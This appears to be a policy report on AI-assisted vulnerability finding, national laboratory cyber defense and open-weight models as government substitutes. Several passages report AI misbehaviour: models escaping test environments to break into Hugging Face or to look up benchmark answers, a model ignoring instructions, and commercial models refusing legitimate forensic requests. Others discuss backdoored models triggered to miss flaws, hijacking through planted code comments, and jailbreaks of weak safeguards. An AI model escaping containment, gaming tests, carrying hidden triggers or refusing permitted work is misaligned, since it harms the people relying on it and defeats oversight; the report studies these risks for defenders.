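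The choice of the Treasury also drew criticism. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, so the department had some reason to be involved. But Moussouris said the Treasury had no relationships with maintainers and researchers, who have worked with CERT/CC for decades and know CISA. Stamos argued that Congress had given this job to CISA and that the administration should rebuild the agency's staff. CISA in effect replied with an August 14 fact sheet saying it was helping to run the clearinghouse, but that doesn't establish who decides when the agencies disagree about which flaw to fix first.

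Moussouris also doubted that CERT/CC had enough money for analysts. Without more analysts, reports could wait for weeks or months. The automated sorting Ruggiero described would address part of this concern. Lorenc called the worry about false reports somewhat outdated, because users of Mythos and similar models had become much better at weeding them out. If Lorenc is right, better sorting will send more reports of real flaws to maintainers who already cannot keep up. Gold Eagle's own searches with Mythos could add to that load. The promised engineers would help, but the government has not said how many there are.

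A central ranking also has limits. Moussouris argued that a hospital, a bank and a federal agency need to make repairs in different orders, and that the answers to two or three of the four questions in CISA's patching directive depend on the organization. CISA answers three of the four centrally, so her count may be too high. Her broader point holds, because only the hospital knows which of its machines it can restart at a given time.

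### The risk in storing unfixed flaws

A database of confirmed, unpatched flaws would be very valuable to a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service, because one break-in could give them flaws they would otherwise have to search for across many separate projects. Moussouris mentions that CISA left keys to its cloud accounts in a public code repository for six months. A similar mistake at Gold Eagle could expose flaws in software that CISA does not use.

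Officials said in July that they were designing the distribution system to prevent leaks. Securing the database reduces the risk, and so does fixing flaws sooner, because an intruder would find fewer unfixed ones. If 100 confirmed flaws arrive each week and each takes eight weeks to fix, an intruder would find about 800. If each takes two weeks, the intruder would find about 200. Faster repair also shortens the time that flawed software stays in use.

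### How far repair can make up for a weaker model

Separate international standards cover the disclosure of flaws and their repair. An organization can be very good at receiving reports and still have no one to write the patches. Moussouris, who helped write both standards, complained that CISA, the NSA and three foreign partners had left the repair standard out of guidance they published in July.

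Anthropic's figures show that flaws can be found faster than they are fixed. In July, Luta Security wrote that 97 of the nearly 1,600 reported flaws had been patched, and warned that Anthropic's public count was out of date. By early November, the patched share had roughly doubled to one in eight, but the number of unpatched flaws had roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Between the two counts, Anthropic reported six or seven new flaws for each one that maintainers patched.

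OpenAI has put more emphasis on repair. Its Patch the Planet program starts by consulting maintainers, and security engineers review findings before passing them on, according to the program's page. Trail of Bits committed its whole security research group to the first phase. By late October, the engineers had developed and tested 661 patches, and maintainers had accepted 458 (69 percent). This rate can't be compared directly with Anthropic's one in eight, because it excludes findings that never got a patch. Still, the acceptance rate suggests that maintainers will accept many AI-assisted patches when someone else has done most of the checking.

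A state with a weaker model could make up for it by adding engineers if the model finds flaws faster than the state can repair them. Suppose the best model would find 100 serious flaws a month in the state's software, the weaker model finds 60 of those, and the state's engineers can repair 20. The state repairs 20 with either model. If it doubles its repair capacity, it repairs 40 with the weaker model, twice as many as it would have with the better model and the original staff. Adding engineers helps until they can repair all 60 flaws the weaker model finds each month.

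The example understates the better model's advantage because it counts every repair as equally valuable. With the better model, the engineers could choose to repair the worst 20 of the 100 flaws. If the weaker model misses severe and mild flaws equally often, it finds only 12 of those 20. Hiring more engineers would not fix the other eight, and an attacker with the better model can find them. The better model may also write better patches, which would save reviewers time. Even so, a state that already has hundreds of confirmed flaws waiting would gain more at first from repairing them than from finding others.

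A state can also get part of the benefit of other people's models by quickly installing the repairs those models make possible. When a company with Mythos finds a flaw in the Linux kernel and the maintainers patch it, a ministry without access to Mythos can install the patch the same day. However, the ministry gets less warning than insiders do. In the PHP case, security companies prepared protections before the public announcement, while outsiders had to wait for the release, and attackers had already started by then. The ministry also can't rely on outsiders to send it patches for software that only it uses.

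A government can hire engineers more easily than it can train a frontier model, but money cannot remove every delay in repairs. It can patch an open-source program without waiting for the maintainers if it is willing to carry the change into each later version. For a closed commercial product, it normally depends on the supplier. Power plants and hospitals also have few chances to stop their machines for an update, however many engineers are available.

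### Could a secret state project share its flaws?

Even companies with no secrets to protect may already hesitate to report an unfixed flaw to the government. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, told GovCIO Media & Research that officials had given little detail about how the law would protect companies that report flaws. Gold Eagle relies on a 2015 information-sharing law that shields companies from some lawsuits and regulatory penalties, but Congress had extended it only through September 2026. A White House official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" unless the law was renewed. Lawyers at Wiley Rein suggest that contracts could provide some protection if it lapsed.

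A secret AI project has a different problem, because reporting a flaw can reveal that the project exists. If only the project uses the flawed code, its engineers can repair it without telling anyone, since nobody else needs the patch. Flaws in shared software are harder to handle. A report about the Linux kernel reveals almost nothing about the sender, because so many organizations use it. But a series of reports about software for linking thousands of graphics processors would suggest that the sender was training a large model, and might indicate what equipment it was using.

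The project could patch its own copy and not report the flaw, but the state's hospitals and ministries would remain exposed if they ran the same software. It could instead have another agency report the flaw without naming the source, after a delay so that the timing reveals nothing. For an American project, the Department of War might be able to make these reports, though the White House's launch announcement mentions no channel for classified reports.

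A foreign government would have to consider who reads its reports to Gold Eagle. The Department of War includes the NSA, which has an interest in using flaws for spying as well as fixing them. At the launch, the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data. A rival state would be unwise to send Gold Eagle an unfixed flaw in its own systems. It could instead report the flaw directly to the maintainers, and still install Gold Eagle's public patches without telling anyone what software it runs.

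## Automated cyber defense at the national laboratories

Power plants and water utilities can rarely stop their machines to install a patch, so their operators also need ways to spot and contain an attacker who gets in. The US Department of Energy's national laboratories study this problem. They have tried both commercial language models and small programs that learn by trial and error. Most of the work is still experimental.

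### What the laboratories bring

Independent operators run the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, which also work for other agencies, as Horizon notes. Three of them (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) help maintain the country's nuclear weapons and have facilities for classified work. Several labs have some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. The labs have about 15,000 scientists, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*. CISA, which lost a third of its staff, doesn't have comparable resources.

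The laboratories also have physical equipment that AI companies lack. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, in Washington State, is one of two laboratories that manage CISA's Control Environment Laboratory Resource, a set of working models of infrastructure. It also uses simulated attacks on scale models to train people who run real infrastructure. By October 2024 it had held four of these sessions that year, according to its *Security Professionals Face Cyberattacks in Real-Time Trainings at PNNL* (2024). Unlike most of the AI projects, this training is in regular use.

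Through another program, CyTRICS, the department tests for vulnerabilities in the control equipment that energy companies buy. Manufacturers and utilities provide some of the equipment, and the department can buy high-risk components itself, according to the Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Buying a product lets the department examine it even if the supplier won't share the source code. A frontier model might speed up the analysis, but the testing can go on without one.

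### A defender that learns by trial and error

*Reinforcement learning* trains a program through repeated attempts. At each step the program receives a description of the situation (the state), chooses an action and gets a score (the reward). Over many attempts it comes to favor the actions that lead to the highest total score. Dutta, Chatterjee and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used this method to train a defender for a simulated network (*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber System Defense under Dynamic Adversarial Uncertainties*, 2023).

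The 17 states represented the attacker's progress, with one for each of 15 attack techniques, one for the start of an attack and one for a failed attack. The defender had 23 actions. It could do nothing, remove every process connected with the attacker's last move, or take one of 21 preventive measures, such as blocking changes to certain system settings. Removing processes or blocking activity could also interrupt people's normal work.

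The reward had three parts:

reward = −(chance that the attacker succeeds × damage) + (damage avoided, if the attacker has given up) − (cost of the action)

Suppose a successful attack does 100 units of damage and a preventive measure deducts 5 from the defender's reward. If the measure holds the attacker at a point where the attack has a 30 percent chance of success, the reward is −30 − 5 = −35. If the defender does nothing and the attacker advances to a point where the chance of success is 50 percent, the reward is −50. If the measure makes the attacker give up, the reward is 100 − 5 = 95. The defender received only these scores, not the formula used to calculate them.

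A deep Q-network performed best of the four learning algorithms compared. It estimates the total reward each action will bring in each state. After every step, it adds the reward just received to 80 percent of its highest estimate for the next state, then shifts the old estimate slightly toward that sum. Later rewards therefore count for less. A reward of 95 two steps away is worth 95 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 61. Because the estimates include later rewards, the program can accept a small loss now, such as an interrupted task, to stop an attack later.

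The team tested the trained defenders against three kinds of attacker:

| | Weakest attacker | Middle attacker | Strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of exploiting a flaw if the defense fails | 75% | 85% | 95% |
| Failures before giving up | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Accuracy of alerts about the attacker's position | 85% | 75% | 65% |
| Attacks stopped by the deep Q-network | 93.3% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
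| Attacks stopped by the next-best algorithm | 89.4% | 80.0% | 63.2% |

The 84.1 percent is the most informative result. Even with no defender, an attacker who succeeds 75 percent of the time and needs seven successes before a fourth failure would lose about 22 percent of attacks. The strongest attacker would almost never lose that way, so nearly all of its defeats are due to the defender. However, the researchers compared the four algorithms only with one another. A fixed rule, such as always removing the attacker's last process, might have done nearly as well.

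No outside vendor supplied a model for this work. The experiments ran on one desktop computer with three modest graphics cards, which any government could afford. The simulation was not public when the paper came out, so another government would have had to build its own.

### Why the result may not carry over to a real network

With 17 states and 23 actions, the defender had only 391 combinations of state and action to learn about. A real network of 50 computers, each either clean or compromised, has more than a quadrillion possible states, before counting what software each computer runs or who is logged in. A program can't try every action in every state, so it has to generalize from the few it has encountered.

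Learning by trial and error also takes many attempts. The deep Q-network settled on a strategy after about 2,000 simulated attacks, and one of the other algorithms needed about 40,000 against the strongest attacker. No utility can let attackers into its control system thousands of times, so the defender has to train in a simulation, and it learns any inaccuracies in that simulation.

This simulation was greatly simplified. All vulnerabilities were equally easy to exploit, attackers never lost progress, and the defender took one action at a time. The attackers could switch methods after a failure but did not learn how the defender behaved. The researchers held back a fifth of the attack sequences for testing, and the results showed that the defender could handle new orders of events. But those sequences used the same 15 techniques as the training, so the test provides little evidence of how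 the defender would handle an unfamiliar technique.

The reward may be the hardest part to get right. Dutta and colleagues drew the number of interrupted tasks from a probability distribution. In a water plant, an interruption might delay a report or stop a pump. If engineers set the penalties for these interruptions badly, the program will learn to defend the network in ways that damage the plant. The researchers list three unsolved problems: people can't easily see why the program chose an action, an attacker might mislead it with false data, and training may not work with many more states and actions.

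Oak Ridge National Laboratory has also studied the subject in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024). The Pacific Northwest defender was a research result, and the paper describing it reports no trial on a working network.

### Rehearsing attacks on a model water plant

Pacific Northwest's later work uses a language model to help human defenders prepare for attacks. When an attack happens elsewhere, defenders usually receive only a written description of it. To test whether their own defenses would stop it, they have to reconstruct the attack and run it, which can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, 2026) describes ALOHA, a harness around Claude that a team led by the data scientist Loc Truong built to do most of this work. The reconstructed attack runs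 in an isolated, offline environment. Defenders see where their protections fail, improve them and repeat the test.

In the summer of 2025, the team tested ALOHA on a model water treatment plant at the facility the laboratory manages for CISA. The rehearsed attack had more than 100 steps, and the work took three hours, compared with the weeks the laboratory estimates it usually takes. The laboratory describes the three hours as the time needed to defend against the attack. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes them as the time needed to reconstruct the attack, which is a smaller claim and fits the software's purpose better. Neither account reports timing a human team on the same job. They also don't give the number of weaknesses found in the plant's defenses, which would be a better measure of safety than the time saved.

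ALOHA also starts from an attack that someone has already described. It can help a utility defend against an attack that has hit another utility, but it wasn't built to search for zero-days.

Anthropic supplied the AI model, and the laboratory supplied the harness, the money, the model water plant and the people who understood it. The team also used Caldera, an open-source tool from the nonprofit MITRE. Anthropic wrote that neither side could have done the experiment without the other. That was probably true of Anthropic, which had no water plant, but the laboratory could perhaps have used another capable AI model. The test ran on Claude Sonnet 4, which was no longer one of Anthropic's best models when the results came out. A state with the harness and the model plant could plausibly get similar results from an open-weight AI model of about the same ability, though neither organization reports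 trying one.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory announced ALOHA, which uses an Anthropic model, on January 8, 2026. Seven weeks later, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The laboratory's announcement does not mention support for any other company's model. At the time of the announcement, the laboratory planned to have more people try ALOHA on other kinds of systems, and Anthropic called the work a proof of concept, so it was not yet in daily use.

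### The department's AI program for the grid

The Energy Department's cybersecurity office combines much of its AI research in a program called AI-FORTS. The department's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* lists three aims: protecting energy systems from attackers who use AI, using AI to defend those systems, and protecting the AI that energy companies rely on. The laboratories develop the tools with universities, and utilities are supposed to try them.

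The program's most specific published results come from Sandia's C2E2, which uses language models to help grid operators see when and where an attack is happening. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026), C2E2 detects and locates threats with 95 percent accuracy and cuts the time needed to prepare grid data from two months to a few hours.

The first figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common attacks were in the test. If a utility checks 10,000 events a day and 10 of them belong to an attack, a system that labels 95 percent of each kind correctly will catch nine or ten of the attack events but also raise about 500 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 50 will be real, and operators who get 500 false alarms a day will start to ignore them. The department's announcement gives neither a false-alarm rate nor the conditions of the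 test. It suggests that utilities already benefit from C2E2 but names none that uses it. Sandia's next task is to prevent hallucinations, which could hide a real attack or produce a false report of one.

The saving in data preparation may be the more dependable gain, because the model doesn't have to judge whether something is an attack and engineers can check the prepared data before they use it.

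In August 2026, Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* announced four more projects:

| Project | Goal |
|---|---|
| CyPhyAI | Combine computer data with physical measurements, then recommend a response or carry it out |
| CALYPSO | Explain the cause of an attack and how confident the system is, using small computers near the equipment |
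| STAISYS | Measure how well AI inside simulated energy systems withstands attacks |
| GANDALF | Use language models to find unusual patterns in grid data, building on C2E2 |

Of the four, CyPhyAI is the most similar to the defender that Pacific Northwest trained in 2023, because it may act without waiting for a person. Its designers will have the same difficulty weighing the harm of an attack against the harm of a wrong response. CALYPSO is relevant to a state worried about losing a vendor's service, because a system that runs on small computers at the site would not need a connection to an outside company. All four are still research goals.

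Lawrence Livermore and the Department of Energy introduced the Mjölnir AI Testbed in April 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed*). Users can attack an AI model there and measure how easily it leaks information or can be manipulated into making errors. According to the department, utilities can then compare models on equal terms before they buy one. A government that had to replace a commercial model could use the same kind of test to check whether the substitute was easier to manipulate.

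AI-FORTS is small for a program serving the whole energy sector. The Department of Energy asked Congress for $27 million for its cybersecurity office's technology development in fiscal year 2027, slightly less than the $29.5 million in prizes for DARPA's contest. That money would also fund research on wildfires, winter storms, attacks on substations and electromagnetic pulses. The request would cut the office's total budget from $190 million to about $160 million.

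Part of the research aims to let energy companies "operate through compromise", meaning they keep essential services running while an intruder is still in the system. That goal makes sense for a defender whose AI is weaker than the attacker's, because it assumes some attacks will get through. Much of the work is ordinary engineering, such as making sure staff can run a pump by hand.

In November, officials said that AI was helping to find vulnerabilities in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). Modeling these dependencies could help decide what to repair first, since a flaw in a substation that supplies a hospital and a water plant matters more than the same flaw in one that supplies a warehouse.

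### OpenAI's model on a classified supercomputer

The laboratories also host a commercial model on their own hardware. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 chips suited to AI work. An OpenAI representative arrived that May with an armed escort, bringing the parameters of the model, o3, in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*.

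The laboratory therefore has a copy of the parameters on a machine not connected to the internet. OpenAI presumably can't change that copy or switch it off remotely. The public accounts do not give the terms of the agreement, so it is unclear whether the company could forbid certain uses or require the laboratory to delete the copy.

Venado first served a wide range of scientific projects, then moved to a classified network in August 2025, according to Vox. The laboratory's August 28 announcement dates the move only to "earlier this year". Researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia can use the model on that network. The move cut off a number of unclassified projects that had been running on the machine. A government with one large computer has to make the same choice between classified and unclassified work, because putting the model on a closed network makes it unavailable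 to everyone outside, including the agencies that defend civilian systems.

It is uncertain whether anyone at the three laboratories uses the model for cyber defense. The January announcement listed better cybersecurity and protection of the power grid among the possible benefits of such partnerships. By August, the model was running on the classified network, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) named research on plutonium aging and on safeguards against biological threats, along with unspecified "other pressing national security research areas". Those areas might include searching classified code for flaws, which the setup would allow without sending the code off that network. Neither announcement mentions a harness built for such a search.

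The model is also in daily use, unlike the department's research prototypes. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was immediately overwhelming and that he was surprised by "how fast people became dependent on it". Unless the laboratory has since installed a newer version, those users still have a model from early 2025. An older model may be fine for studying plutonium, but it is a bigger handicap in cyber defense, where attackers can switch to each new model as it comes out.

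### Tasks under the 2026 memorandum

The president's June memorandum on AI in national security gave the Secretary of Energy a part in several tasks but did not assign any of them to a laboratory by name. The president's science adviser and the White House budget office lead the plan for secure computing and an AI test range, with the Energy Department's help. The department also shares responsibility for exchanging data and models between agencies.

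The Energy Secretary's assignment is to develop AI for national security through the Genesis Mission, the department's program to speed up science with AI. Most of the program's publicly described projects so far have other aims. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, reported in July that Los Alamos and Sandia are to lead 13 of them, in fields such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals.

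The deadlines for the computing plan and the exchanges passed in early autumn, but the White House did not require officials to publish the results, so outsiders may not learn what was delivered. Pacific Northwest's model plants and Sandia's simulated energy systems would fit well in a cyber defense range, but the memorandum describes the range only as serving national security, which could equally mean testing AI for weapons or intelligence analysis.

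Los Alamos National Laboratory is adding secure computing capacity, which it planned before the memorandum. It expects its Mission supercomputer to begin operating in 2027 and to run only classified work. A second machine, Vision, is for less sensitive research and could restore some of what scientists lost when Venado moved. By July 2026, the first server for a test bed was arriving, according to the laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026). The laboratory designed both systems to run AI agents as well as simulations, so cyber defenders could use them for long searches of classified code if weapons scientists leave enough machine time.

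## Open-weight and government-hosted models as substitutes

Los Alamos National Laboratory has a commercial model on its own machine because OpenAI agreed to provide a copy. A government without such an agreement can download an open-weight model, use a tool that a vendor runs in a government cloud, build its own agents around whatever model it can still buy, or train a model itself. Downloading is the cheapest of the options that no company or foreign government can later take away, so it matters a lot how good open-weight models are at vulnerability discovery and cyber defense.

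### How far open-weight models trail in cyber work

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It was probably the strongest open-weight model for cyber work at the time.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the open-weight model GLM-5.2 with closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated network of about 20 company computers. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from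 six to ten for most of 2025. It treats the simulated network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also found the model's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. However, the best closed models had improved a lot between February and June, so a gap of a few months meant a large difference in scores:

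| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: build attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21.4% | 38.1% | 57.2% |
| CTF Archive: solve hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 48.4% | 65.6% |
| PortBench: rewrite a program in another language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 80.1% |

ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw and the patch that fixed it, so it measures the ability to build attacks, which defenders need less than the ability to find flaws. PortBench may be a better measure of repair ability, since writing a good patch takes general programming skill. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so models can't have trained on it. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, against 89.6 for Mythos Preview, a much smaller gap than on PortBench. An agency that wants patches from an open-weight model should probably trust PortBench more.

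In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that it scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the top US models. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 flaws, while the best US models did so on an average of 20.

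In August, Z.ai reported that its next model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Mythos Preview had scored 83.1 percent in April. The small difference means little because the developers may have used different harnesses. Still, an open-weight model had apparently caught up on this test in about four months.

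Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the 日本時事新聞 report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). The security firm Irregular had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. This was Irregular's best result from an openly available model, but it was behind the leading closed models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

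The research group Epoch AI combines several cyber tests into one index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave these scores in October, with a warning that some rest on only a few tests:

| Model | Released | Cyber index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
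| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | By October 2026 | 171 |

In late October, Epoch estimated the gap between open-weight and closed models at six to seven months. Z.ai had planned to publish the parameters at the end of August, when the gap would have been only four or five months. Between open-weight releases, the gap grows because closed models keep improving.

Open-weight models also trail closed models in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best public closed model when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3. This gap is much smaller than the one in cyber work, but Raschka's index does not measure cyber skills, so a government should not treat the result as evidence that K3.1 Pro finds vulnerabilities as well as a closed model from September.

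### Running a model on the government's own machines

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own government-controlled cloud servers, without sending anything to the developer, Z.ai. It used a compressed version that stores each parameter in one byte, because Z.ai seems to serve the same version to its customers. To check that the compression and its own settings had not hurt the model's performance, CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and got the same results.

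Larger models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, which would need nearly 3 terabytes of memory at one byte each. Nvidia's H200, one of the chips CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes, so an agency would need about 20 of them just to load the model, and more to run many searches at once. An agency can rent this hardware, but on an air-gapped network it has to buy and maintain the machines.

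Open-weight models can still be cheap to use. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt on a simulated network cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. An agency with its own machines would pay for hardware and electricity instead, and its cost per search would depend on how heavily it used the machines.

Self-hosting a model has already helped one defender respond to an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that distributes AI models. Aspen Digital recounts that commercial models then blocked Hugging Face's requests for forensic analysis because the requests resembled misuse. The company used GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure instead. A government could face the same refusals during an attack, even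 with a paid account in good standing.

### A worked example of the lag

A government would usually be further behind than these gaps suggest, because it has to approve a model before using it on a sensitive network. Suppose an open-weight model is 5 months behind the frontier at release, an agency takes 6 months to approve it, and the agency replaces it after 12 months of use. All three numbers are assumptions, though the first is close to the gaps measured in 2026. The model would be 11 months behind when the agency starts using it and 23 months behind when the agency replaces it, for an average lag of 17 months.

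| Assumptions | Behind at release | Approval | Replaced every | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, slow procedures | 5 months | 6 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Open-weight model, fast procedures | 5 months | 1 month | 4 months | 8 months |
| Newest closed model from a vendor, slow procedures | 0 months | 6 months | 12 months | 12 months |

In the first case, 12 of the 17 months come from the agency's own procedures. An agency that speeds these up can use an open-weight model that is newer than the closed model a slow agency gets directly from a vendor. Replacing models more often takes more work, since someone has to test each model and adjust the harness to it.

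In December 2026, an agency using a seventeen-month-old model would have one from July 2025, just after the final of DARPA's contest. A model from that time can still do useful work, as the contest systems showed, but AISI's latest results suggest how much such an agency would be missing. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger defenses than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, first released to selected customers around the end of June, failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra, which was out by October, succeeded in every completed run.

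*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to break in. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. The same models would do worse against an alert defender. Even so, the model that always got in was just a few months newer than one that never did.

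Attackers don't need an agency's approval to download a model. An attacker who starts using a new open-weight model on the day it comes out would be about a year ahead of the slow agency in the example, even though both have the same models to choose from. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It found the flaws by working backward from patches that had not yet reached users. An agency could defend itself against such attacks by installing updates faster, whatever model it had.

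### Foreign models on sensitive networks

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, including six of the top seven in early July across three rankings that Aspen Digital cites. A government that considers China a rival may hesitate to use these models to inspect its code.

Running the model inside an air-gapped network removes one of the main worries, because the model cannot send the code to its developer from there. If the model has internet access, however, an agent that can use a browser or a command line could send data out.

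Isolation would not protect an agency from a model trained to do its job badly. A developer could in principle train a model to overlook a certain kind of flaw, or to write a patch with a subtle weakness, when the code appears to belong to a foreign military. The model would behave normally in ordinary tests, so the agency would have to guess what triggers the bad behavior. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, it said it was responsible for assessing vulnerabilities and foreign influence arising from the use of rivals' AI. However, its security tests of GLM-5.2 covered hijacking by outsiders and refusals of dangerous requests, which wouldn't reveal a hidden trigger.

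An agency can limit the damage without finding the trigger. It can plant flaws in its own code to measure what the model misses, have a model from another country review the patches, and let people decide which patches to install. Conventional fuzzers also help because they don't share the model's blind spots.

Outsiders could also try to hijack an otherwise trustworthy model by planting instructions in the code and comments that a vulnerability-finding agent reads. None of CAISI's 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. It also resisted attacks designed specifically for it better than other open-weight models did, though not as well as closed US models.

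Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Irregular found GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, and that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did something worse, so a model's country of origin isn't a good guide to this risk. An agency should confine any model it asks to look for ways into systems.

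GLM-5.3's weak safeguards could help an agency, because the model is less likely to refuse legitimate security work. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past those safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but they acknowledge that the model can help defenders. The weak safeguards also help attackers, which increases the number of attacks an agency has to defend against.

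The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-source models in mid-July. A ban could forbid agencies to use even the copies they already held, much as the Pentagon barred Claude. Amazon released the parameters of an American alternative, Ergo, on December 1, 2026, and Raschka considers it the leading US open-weight model. It trails China's Kimi K3.1 Pro by about three months on general ability, which is a rough measure of how far behind agencies would be if they avoided Chinese models. For verified defenders, Cisco has also released Antares, a family of small open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities.

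The supply of strong open-weight models may not last either. A state can keep the copies it has, but it can't make a foreign company publish its next model. Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it. On the company's own test of exploiting real flaws, a version trained with the material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. That was still a big improvement over Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3 percent. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first.

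### Whether a harness can close the gap

If a weaker model with a good harness finds the same flaws as a stronger one, the gap between models matters less. Several companies and researchers say it does, but they have tested different things:

| Test | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Niels Provos | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in a harness, against Mythos's published findings | Reproduced some of the findings |
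| Aisle | Available and open-source models in harnesses, against Mythos's findings in some open-source code | The company claims to match or exceed them |
| Semgrep | GLM-5.2, two Claude Code setups and Semgrep's own system, on flaws in access rules | GLM-5.2 beat Claude Code but lost to Semgrep's system |
| Graphistry | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus in Graphistry's harness, on 59 security challenges | GLM-5.2 solved 28, Opus in the harness 35 |
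| Forescout | 50 models, some with an open-source harness called RAPTOR | Four new flaws in the network program OpenNDS |

Aspen Digital describes the work by Provos and Aisle but does not specify whether the models searched whole programs or only the places where Mythos had found something. If they searched only those places, the results are little evidence of how well they would search new code.

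The Semgrep test used *insecure direct object references*, flaws that let a user open someone else's record by changing a number in a request. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports F1 scores of 39 percent for GLM-5.2, 37 and 28 percent for the Claude Code setups, and 53 to 61 percent for Semgrep's purpose-built system. F1 combines the share of flaws found with the share of reports that are correct. A model with 39 percent on both would find 39 of 100 flaws and produce 61 false reports. None of the setups was good enough to use without people checking the results.

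Semgrep's result favors harnesses, but the company sells software for finding flaws, and its own product won the test it designed. Graphistry also has a product to promote. In both tests, the winning setup differed from the others in more than its harness, so the scores can't show how much the harness contributed.

Forescout's result is the most convincing because nobody knew about the four flaws in OpenNDS beforehand. One was in code that the company's analysts had already examined by hand, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*. Forescout rated Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, as the two best it tested. But one program is a small sample, and Mythos didn't search it for comparison. Forescout acknowledged that these models may not match Mythos in scale, speed or quality.

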